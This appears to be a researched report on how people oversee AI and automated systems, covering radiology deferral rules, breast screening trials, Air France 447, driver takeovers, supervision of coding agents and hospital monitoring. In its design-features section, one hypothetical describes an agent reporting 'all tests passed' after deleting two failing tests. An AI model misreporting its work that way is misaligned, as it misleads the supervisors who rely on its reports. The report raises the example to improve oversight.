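*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where DGP stands for "data-generating process", supports part of this account. It also reports automation neglect and uses the radiologists' data for comparison.

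Staff may become less likely to neglect an AI's advice as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, and by the second year 12%. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged cases and others almost none.

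Agreement rates cannot show whether the fall happened because radiologists had learned to value a good system or because they had stopped checking it. Patient mortality did not change, but a few extra missed clots or unnecessary treatments would be hard to detect from mortality alone.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, the best design gives each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a later editorial in which one of these researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argue for separate roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which the AI handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. A hospital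 that adopts this proposal still needs a rule for dividing the images.

### Deferral by expected cost

A simple rule sends each case to whichever party has the lower expected cost. Suppose that an error costs 100 units, a person's review costs 3, and the person is right 90% of the time. Her expected cost is the review plus a 10% chance of an error:

3 + 0.10 × 100 = 13

The AI's review costs almost nothing, so its expected cost is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by 100. If its confidence is 0.85, the expected cost is 15, and the case goes to the person. If its confidence is 0.88, the expected cost is 12, and the AI keeps the case. The AI's expected cost equals the person's at a confidence of 0.87.

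In general, let *c* be the AI's confidence, *h* the person's accuracy, *r* the cost of a review and *E* the cost of an error. The case should go to the person if

*c* < *h* − *r*/*E*

The cut-off depends on the job and on the staff, as the table shows for a review that costs 3.

| Cost of an error | Person's accuracy | Person's expected cost | Confidence below which the person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
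| 100 | 90% | 13 | 87% |
| 20 | 90% | 5 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 103 | 89.7% |
| 100 | 97% | 6 | 94% |
| 100 | 70% | 33 | 67% |

More serious errors raise the cut-off for handing a case to a person, but never above the person's own accuracy, because beyond that point the person is more likely than the AI to make a mistake.

The rule should use the person's accuracy on the cases it would send her, which may be lower than her accuracy on all cases because what is hard for the AI is often hard for people too. If she is right on 90% of all cases but only 70% of those she would be sent, a case where the AI's confidence is 0.85 should stay with the AI, at an expected cost of 15 instead of 33. The rule also assumes that she doesn't see the AI's doubtful answer. If she does, the employer should measure her accuracy with that answer on the screen.

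Cases can also be divided by the patient's risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an analysis by Dai and Singh (2023) that favours using AI to screen low-risk patients before they see a specialist, which avoids unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, the analysis favours using AI as a second opinion after the specialist, which reduces missed diagnoses. For patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, it was sometimes better not to use AI at all. That last result is hard to reconcile with Afroogh and colleagues' claim that their own framework leaves no justification for people working without AI.

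### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated. Suppose outputs with a stated confidence of 0.88 are right only 78% of the time. The rule keeps these cases with the AI because the stated confidence implies an average cost of 12. The true average cost is 22, which is 9 more than the 13 a person would have cost. If the AI is underconfident, the rule sends too many cases to people. For example, if outputs marked 0.85 are right 95% of the time, the rule sends them to a person at a cost of 13 when the AI would have cost 5.

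The hypothetical diagnostic system in the earlier calibration table gave 400 of its 1,000 diagnoses an average confidence of 95%. Applied to each group's average confidence, the rule would leave those 400 cases with the AI and send the other 600 to a doctor. The hospital would expect 20 errors among the 400, at a cost of 2,000, but would get 56, at a cost of 5,600. Doctors who were right 90% of the time would have handled the same 400 cases at a cost of 5,200. With accurate confidence figures, the rule would have sent all 1,000 cases to a doctor.

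A developer can use past cases to learn when to rely on the AI, rather than taking its confidence at face value. CoDoC, an early medical example that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, used the AI's scores, clinicians' recorded opinions and the true diagnoses to learn at which scores to rely on the AI and at which to defer to a clinician. If an AI was often wrong at a score of 0.95, CoDoC could learn to defer at that score. The researchers tested it on historical records, so no clinicians worked under the rule. A rule learned from old cases can also go out of date through drift.

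### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of work on real patients. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

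The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but the software hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to display them only at the end of the reading. The trial therefore both divided cases and used a form of cognitive forcing.

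| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false positives. The final results cover *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. This met the trial's main goal of showing that AI support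 was not more than 20% worse.

The trial does not establish that fewer cancers were missed, because the difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless presents the result as fewer missed cancers, and says that many Swedish regions have started to use the method. The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of those would have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11, so most would probably have caused symptoms later or, in some women, never. Many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so early treatment may well help, but the trial's main outcome was interval cancer, not death.

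MASAI is strong evidence for this arrangement but not for leaving cases to an AI, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the AI's score decided only whether a second radiologist read it too. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the delay in displaying them.

The AI's score is least helpful for the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, examined the version of the AI that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, each of the other 55% would have had one reader, who would have seen a reassuring score beside the image. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet. A newer version gave the top score to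 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found and 44.5% of interval cancers, so it improved only on the cancers that radiologists already found.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish project, people read the mammograms first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their readings. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Three readings were better than conventional screening, but keeping both radiologists on every mammogram gives up the main saving that MASAI achieved.

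### What staff no longer see

A rule that lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about also changes what staff can learn about its accuracy. Suppose the AI decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 97% of them right, but would have gotten only 70% right on the 200 it defers to staff. Nobody sees its 24 errors on the cases it decides. Staff who look up its answers to the deferred cases find 60 errors in 200, and may conclude that the AI is wrong 30% of the time, when its error rate across all 1,000 cases is 8.4%.

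They also learn about the AI's errors only from cases in which it was unsure, which the rule already catches, and get no experience of cases in which it was confident and wrong. If drift doubled the number of confident errors from 24 to 48, the queue of deferred cases could look the same.

The queue may also take longer than the employer expects. The estimate of 17 hours for 200 X-rays was based on the time an average case takes. If the deferred cases are harder and take ten minutes each, doctors need about 33 hours, which saves no time over checking the AI's answers to all 1,000. Doctors also get no easy cases between the hard ones.

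A hospital can recover some of the lost information by sending staff a random sample of the cases the AI would have kept. These should arrive in the same queue without a label, so that doctors do not treat them as easy. In the example, a 5% sample contains 40 cases and, on average, 1.2 errors. There is about a 30% chance that it contains none, so staff can learn very little from one batch. Over ten batches, the hospital would expect 12 errors, or 24 if the rate had doubled, a difference large enough to notice.

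When a doctor disagrees with a highly accurate AI, the doctor is usually wrong, so the hospital needs to settle each disagreement with a later test result or another reader before it counts an error against the AI.

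## Can a person take over after long reliance on the system?

Some AI systems run a process that keeps changing, such as driving a car, flying an aircraft or infusing a drug, whereas an X-ray stays the same while a doctor reads it. A person who has to take over a changing process may have only seconds to do it, after hours with little to do.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the dose of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. It has worked well for six hours when the drip line comes loose. The pressure falls, and the system raises the dose. To take over, a nurse has to notice that something is wrong, work out the state of the patient and the pump, decide what to do, and act. If she notices the falling pressure but not the loose line, she may raise the dose further. The patient would get far too much of the drug when somebody reconnected the line.

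Researchers call the knowledge the nurse needs *situation awareness*. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. Noticing the falling pressure is perception, and working out that the line is loose is comprehension. To decide well, she must also project how fast the pressure will fall and what the raised dose will do once the line is back in place. Her decision and action come after situation awareness and can go wrong even when it is sound. For example, she may lack the skill to put in a new line.

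The nurse also needs to know what the machine is doing. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists what people must know about a teammate, including its current status, its ability to do its tasks, the effects of those tasks and its projected actions. Here, the nurse must know what dose the pump is giving now and whether the system is about to raise it again.

All four steps must fit within the same limited time. If the pressure becomes dangerous after 90 seconds, and the nurse takes 40 seconds to notice, 30 to find the loose line, 10 to decide and 20 to reconnect it, she is 10 seconds too late. A louder alarm or a message that the line has no flow could save those 10 seconds.

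### Why better automation can make takeovers worse

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, mostly monitoring and rare interventions. Operators get little practice at the task but have to perform it when it is hardest, so they need more training than they did before automation.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites two later findings alongside Bainbridge's argument. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improves results while everything works, but makes people more dependent on it, which can worsen their performance when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an *automation conundrum*: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less its operators know about the situation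 and the less likely they are to take over successfully. This is partly because people use automation to free themselves for other work, so they are often looking elsewhere.

Staff getting out of practice does not by itself mean a workplace should automate less, because a large enough drop in system failures can make up for the lost skill. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and staff recover from 90 of the failures, leaving 10 accidents. A better version fails only 20 times, but staff are out of practice and recover from only 40% of failures. There will then be 12 accidents, so the workplace is less safe than before. If the better version fails only 10 times a year, there cannot be more than 10 accidents, even if staff never recover from a failure.

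Endsley concludes in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) that the conundrum will undermine safety in many applications as long as they depend on human oversight and intervention. It makes a particular system more dangerous if staff lose the ability to handle failures faster than failures become rarer, so an employer cannot judge the danger from the failure rate alone.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the amount of automation. Many use *levels of automation*, which rank designs by how much of a task the machine does. At a low level, the infusion system might only display the pressure trend. At a higher level, it might suggest a dose for the nurse to approve. At the highest, it would set the dose itself.

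Critics, including Dekker and Woods (2002) and Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), object that these scales have little scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Handing the dose to a machine removes one task from the nurse but also gives her the new job of watching the machine. Kaber and Endsley replied separately in 2018 that the levels can change during the work, give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, and help researchers predict effects on awareness, workload and performance.

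The experiments partly support the defenders, because people had better situation awareness at intermediate levels than under full automation. But the National Academies committee found that the improvement was generally too small to overcome the problems of taking over. It also found that AI that gathers and combines information is the least likely to leave people unprepared, while AI that does everything from collecting data to acting is the most likely. Levels are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they can't show whether a particular nurse would find the loose line.

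### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft fell from cruising altitude into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

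The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012. The aircraft had *stalled*, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time after disconnection | What the crew could see or hear | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A light and a sound announce that the autopilot has disconnected | The pilot flying says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
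| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly | The other pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 seconds | The speed displays have collapsed | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 seconds | A screen lists faults, none of which names the airspeed | The other pilot reads them out in a disorganised way |
| 20 to 31 seconds | The instruments show a climb | The other pilot asks for a descent, and the pilot flying lowers the nose too little |
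| 31 seconds | The left speed display works again | The climb continues |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds, and the aircraft soon begins to shake | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up, and neither pilot mentions the warning |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops | The co-pilots say that they have lost control |
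| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end | |

The pilots noticed at once that they had to take over, because the autopilot's disconnection was impossible to miss. They did not notice the false speeds, which were much less conspicuous. A silent error is harder to notice because nothing prompts the crew to take control. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in before the ship ran aground.

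Working out the state of the aircraft was much harder. Its computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they did not display this to the crew. The messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

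Although both pilots realised within about ten seconds that the speeds were wrong, neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA suggests that they did not connect the problem with the procedure because the real event looked different from the simulator exercise they had practised, in which no fault messages appeared. One pilot then tried to help by switching the data source for his colleague's display, but this prolonged the false reading because the original source was about to recover.

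The stall warning itself became misleading. By design, the system treated its readings of the wings' angle as invalid when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, and the warning then stopped. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the problem. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose up, which was wrong but seemed to solve the problem because the warning stopped.

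He may also have followed faulty guidance from the flight director, which shows pilots where to steer. It disappeared and reappeared several times, and it was showing a nose-up command when the long stall warning began. The BEA thinks this probably influenced him, though nobody can know what he was thinking. If it did, this was a case of automation bias, since the stall warning and the shaking both contradicted the flight director.

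The pilots' decisions were inconsistent because they had never settled on a diagnosis. The pilot flying reduced thrust, which would suit an aircraft flying too fast, and later selected full thrust, which would suit a stall. His first control movements were also abrupt and excessive for that altitude. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls only at lower altitudes, in exercises where they expected the warning. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly safely.

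One accident cannot show how often takeovers fail. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and stayed close to their flight path, even though they had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either. The accident flight also combined many difficulties, including darkness, turbulence and surprise, so we cannot tell how much long reliance on the autopilot contributed. But the investigators did not consider this crew unusual. In earlier incidents, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

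Whether this was an automation failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended, but the aircraft as a whole gave its crew poor information. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* discusses the limits of the concept as a system's boundaries expand. It suggests that classifying failures may do little to explain how to prevent them, but could help testers identify hazards.

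### What colleagues tell each other

On flight 447, the co-pilots at first divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other dealing with the fault. But they did not tell each other clearly what they were trying to do. The pilot flying never stated a target for the aircraft's path, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving his control stick. The other pilot asked him to descend without giving an altitude or nose angle to aim for. The BEA still judged that these requests would have been enough in the short term if the pilot flying had followed them fully.

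It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his replacement, but after the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced one took the lead without either of them saying so. The more experienced co-pilot later took the controls, and the other took them back almost immediately without announcing it.

*How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures* (Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues, 2025) compared hierarchical and self-managed teams that ran automated machines in a laboratory version of a factory, with the help of an AI assistant. The self-managed teams communicated more often and better, produced more and made fewer errors. In the researchers' statistical model, communication accounted for the whole effect of team structure.

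This last result is weaker than the comparison between the teams, because the experiment set the teams' structure but not how much they talked. Teams that solved problems well may have had more to talk about, or something else may have improved both their communication and their problem solving. The experiment also doesn't show that a cockpit should have no leader. A factory team can stop to discuss a fault, whereas the co-pilots had less than a minute, and their difficulties came partly from uncertainty about who was leading. A team could have a clear leader and still expect everybody to say what they see and intend to do. Krzywdzinski and colleagues mention better communication within hierarchies as an alternative to self-management.

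Automation can also disrupt coordination when it works well. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, replacing one person with an automated player made teams perform worse at a video game, even though the AI played better than humans. The teams had more coordination failures, and trust and effort fell among the remaining players. The experiment did not involve a breakdown or a takeover, but it suggests that a team with an automated member may already be coordinating less well when a failure begins.

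### How long does a driver need?

Researchers have often measured takeovers in driving, mostly in simulators. The car typically issues a *takeover request*, such as a tone and a light, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or switch off the automation.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from less than a second to about 20 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the takeover request used sound or vibration, not just a visual signal. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

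An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26. A system designed around the average time would leave many drivers without enough time to take over.

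Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally less well. A fast takeover can therefore mean that the driver acted before working out what was happening. Control can also take time to recover. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after they resumed control. Whether drivers avoid the hazard and how well they control the car afterwards are better measures of safety than takeover time.

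Almost all of these takeover times are measured from a request to take over. If a car misreads a lane marking and issues no request, the driver must first notice the error, which adds time. Participants in a simulator also know that researchers are watching them and probably expect something to happen, so a driver on her two-hundredth uneventful commute may be slower.

### Skill and vigilance

Pilots and drivers can lose practice because automation does the routine work. Doctors usually still do the procedure themselves when AI helps, but they may come to depend on its prompts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examined this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can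 turn into cancer. The system marks possible growths on the screen.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

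It is less certain that the AI caused the drop. The study was observational and compared two periods, between which other things may have changed too. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex could not correct for. The doctors were experienced and three months is a short time to lose a skill, so they may have kept the skill but become less attentive when no marks appeared on the screen.

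These explanations call for different remedies. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice, while one who waits for the AI's marks may only need a reminder that they are switched off. Researchers could find out whether AI is the cause by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without it for several months and then testing all of them without it.

Attention is a problem even for people whose skills are intact. The National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. If the infusion system makes one serious error per 1,000 hours and a nurse supervises it for 36 hours a week, she will encounter an error about once every 28 weeks. Asking her to watch more carefully is unlikely to help for long, because almost everything she sees will be normal. A more informative screen will not help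 either unless something makes her look at it.

### Supervising agents that work for hours

An AI *agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, changing code and running tests. A person may set the task, do other work for several hours and return to a long record of what the agent did. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents which can learn, adapt and operate on their own require new protocols for interacting with them and delegating work.

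The supervisor of such an agent resembles the captain of flight 447, who returned to the cockpit after a minute and a half and had to judge a situation he had not seen develop. He would have needed to ask his colleagues what had happened in order to diagnose it, but there was no time. A supervisor of a coding agent usually has the time, but may have to reconstruct hundreds of actions.

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Anthropic reported in a 2026 post about its coding agent, Claude Code, that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so we can't infer from the approval rate how carefully users checked them. If users approved harmful requests at the same rate as the others, the prompts would stop only 7% of the harmful ones.

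Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Counting a turn as the agent's work between one user message and the next, they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

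Experienced users therefore seem to replace step-by-step approval with monitoring and occasional intervention. This could be an improvement, because it saves their attention for when something looks wrong. But the study does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. People who used the product for 750 sessions may also have differed from new users from the start, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

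An employer has to balance the time a supervisor spends checking an agent against the amount of work that may build on an undetected error. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute for four hours. If a supervisor spends 20 seconds approving each of the 240 actions, approvals take 80 minutes and interrupt her other work 240 times. If she checks only at the end, an error at a random point will have an average of 120 later actions built on it. If she checks once an hour, the average falls to 30. Four five-minute checks would take 20 minutes in total, but they would help only if she recognised the error when she saw it.

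Hourly checks also don't protect against actions that do their damage immediately, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. A person must approve these beforehand, and a supervisor who sees five requests a day can examine each one more closely than one who sees 240. But the National Academies committee notes that in cybersecurity, an AI system may have to act before any person could respond.

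### Design features that help people take over

Designers can support different steps of a takeover, but each feature has a limit.

| Feature | What it helps with | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice with a reason | Noticing, and working out the state | The system has to detect the problem |
| Summary of the current state | Working out the state | The summary may repeat the system's error |
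| Safe holding state | Time to understand and decide | Some processes have no safe pause |
| Reversible actions | Correcting a late or wrong decision | Some effects cannot be undone |
| Scheduled manual work | Skill, and knowledge of the process | Staff may do the task less well than the system |

Flight 447 is strong evidence for giving a reason with the notice. The computers had already detected the inconsistent speeds, so they had the information needed to display "airspeed unreliable". That message might have led the crew to the right procedure, although pilots who ignored a stall warning could have ignored it too. In driving, earlier notice gives people time to look before they act. A system cannot give early notice of a statistical failure, because it has not detected anything wrong.

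A summary saves a supervisor from reading the whole record, but it should separate what the system measured from what it concluded. For the infusion, the nurse can check "pressure 70 and falling, dose doubled in ten minutes, no flow in the line", whereas "Patient not responding to treatment" gives her only the system's mistaken diagnosis. Similarly, an agent's report that "all tests passed" is misleading if it omits that the agent deleted the two tests that failed. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator*, Endsley also recommends keeping automation simple enough for people to understand.

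When a person needs longer to understand the situation than the process allows, a safe holding state can give them the extra time. An automated car can slow down and stop at the side of the road, and a coding agent can stop working. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but the procedure for unreliable airspeed gives pilots a nose angle and thrust setting that keep the aircraft safe while they find the fault. The infusion system is harder to pause, since stopping the drug could kill the patient. It could keep giving the last dose that worked, though that would also be wrong if the patient's condition had changed.

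Errors that are noticed late do less harm if the system's actions can be undone. A coding agent can work on a copy of the files, so that a supervisor can discard an afternoon's work and start again. This is probably the most useful feature where errors are silent, because nobody has to notice them immediately. But the supervisor has to find the error before the work is used outside the copy. In a hospital, for example, restoring an altered record doesn't reverse the effects of a drug that the patient has already received.

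In experiments reviewed by the National Academies committee, returning some of the work to manual control at intervals improved engagement, performance and skill retention. Either the system or the person can decide when to switch. People generally performed better when they made the decision themselves, and preferred to, but few studies have tested this. Operators may also be too busy to switch, a problem that a fixed schedule avoids.

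People may make more errors than the system during these practice periods. Suppose the infusion system makes one serious error per 1,000 hours and a nurse makes three. If she controls the dose for one hour in every twelve, the average rises from 1 to about 1.17 per 1,000 hours. If half of all serious errors previously went uncorrected, practice would have to bring that share below about 43% to make up for the extra errors. A hospital could avoid the extra errors by using a simulator, but simulator training helps little when the exercises are predictable and the real event looks different, as happened with the crew of flight 447.

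Manual work can also expose errors that set off no alarm. While the nurse sets the dose, the software can record, without showing her, the dose it would have chosen. If the two doses differ widely, the hospital has a reason to investigate.

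## What must employers and regulators provide?

A nurse who sees that an infusion system is giving the wrong dose can correct it only if her employer has made that possible. She may need a doctor's permission to change the dose, or be too busy with another patient. Her manager may treat overrides as mistakes, or blame her if the patient gets worse after she overrides the system. Better displays and training will not remove any of these obstacles.

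### Why staff may see an error and let it stand

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories with a computer-scored questionnaire, and the category determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Observers blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective. Most of the categories may have been right, so the low rate does not prove that clerks let errors through.

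Targets can also discourage staff from using their authority. In 2023, the STAT journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth told employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted, which is about four hours for a predicted stay of 17 days. UnitedHealth said that the tool guided staff and did not decide coverage. Even if the target applied to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others.

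An employer who wants staff to catch errors should not reward agreement with the AI. Setting a target for overrides would be no better, because staff could meet it by rejecting correct outputs. A fairer way to assess staff is to take cases where the correct answer later became known, and count both the AI errors they corrected and the errors they introduced.

Requiring doctors to justify an override in writing, while letting them accept an output with one click, discourages disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends explicit rules for overrides. It also recommends that clinicians record how they interpreted an output when it materially affects care, whether they accepted or overrode it, so that others can reconstruct the decision later. However, it warns against documenting everything defensively.

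### How many people does review take?

Suppose a hospital's AI system produces 600 outputs a day and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one. The checks take 20 hours. If doctors disagree with 5% of the outputs, and each of these 30 disagreements takes another ten minutes to settle, the total rises to 25 hours. If each doctor can spend five hours of a shift on this work, the hospital needs five doctors a day.

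If the hospital assigns only three doctors, they have 15 hours. Settling the disagreements still takes five hours, which leaves ten for 600 checks, or one minute each. The doctors could instead keep to two minutes per check, but then they would have time to check only 360 outputs and settle the disagreements about them, leaving 240 unchecked. They could also save time by disagreeing less often, since each disagreement takes as long as five checks. If the hospital looked only at whether a doctor had signed each output, it would not notice which of these had happened.

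The calculation assumes that work can wait until a doctor is free. If 120 of the outputs arrive in one hour, they need about five hours of work, so five doctors could keep up only if all five were free for that hour.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that "rushed" health care leaves clinicians little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the short term, he proposes giving clinicians clear and limited roles, supported by training and monitoring. A related objection, published in BMJ Future Health (2026), is that clinicians already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention must now also oversee algorithms whose workings they cannot see.

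An employer who cannot afford enough reviewers can reduce the number of reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, suggests matching oversight to clinical risk. Staff might audit administrative outputs afterwards, while treatment decisions would need a check beforehand and a clear way to refer them to someone more senior. In the example, if 300 of the 600 outputs were administrative and staff audited one in ten of those and checked all the others, they would check 330 outputs a day. At the same rate of disagreement, that would take just under 14 hours, which three doctors could manage.

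### What an organisation can detect

One clinician sees too few cases to notice most changes in a system's error rate. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, she can expect one extra error in every 20 cases, a difference that chance alone often produces. An organisation can pool the cases of all its staff to detect these changes.

Suppose a hospital checks a random sample of the system's outputs against answers that later became known. It investigates if it finds so many errors that a system with a 5% error rate would make at least that many in fewer than 5% of such samples. The table shows how well this works for samples of different sizes.

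| Cases with known answers | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alert if the error rate is still 5% | Chance of an alert if it has risen to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 13% |
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 4.4% | 86% |

The hospital therefore needs about 200 cases to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. A doctor who learns the right answer in 20 cases a month would take ten months to collect them, while 20 such doctors pooling their cases would take about two weeks.

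Errors that affect only some patients take longer to find. If patients over 80 make up a tenth of the cases, the 20 doctors need five months to collect 200 cases from that group. The hospital can speed this up by checking a larger share of older patients' results.

Repeated tests also produce false alerts. If the hospital tests a separate batch of 200 cases every month and the error rate stays at 5%, it has about a 42% chance of at least one false alert in a year. An alert should therefore lead to a closer look at the system rather than an automatic shutdown.

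Override rates are available sooner than error rates, because they can be calculated before the right answers are known, but they are harder to interpret. If staff override half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% raises overrides only from 7.25% to 9.5% of outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the hospital needs roughly 900 outputs, compared with about 150 if it knows the right answers. At 600 outputs a day, collecting 900 takes a day and a half, so the override rate could still give a warning before the error rate does.

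The override rate can also stay the same while staff miss more errors. If the system gets worse and staff become less careful, overriding 27.5% of wrong outputs instead of 50%, the override rate stays at 7.25% but missed errors rise from 25 to 72.5 per 1,000 outputs. A hospital needs a sample of verified answers to detect this.

Staff can report things that statistics don't show, such as a new laboratory machine that gives results in different units. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends reporting routes that are easy for frontline staff and patients to use, and an advance plan for returning to the old way of working. Someone with the power to switch the system off needs to be responsible for the reports. Otherwise, each nurse may keep correcting the same fault for their own patients.

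Many hospitals seem to do little to help clinicians oversee AI systems after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This finding does not fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Researchers often publish soon after a launch and may leave out routine arrangements, so some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not mention.

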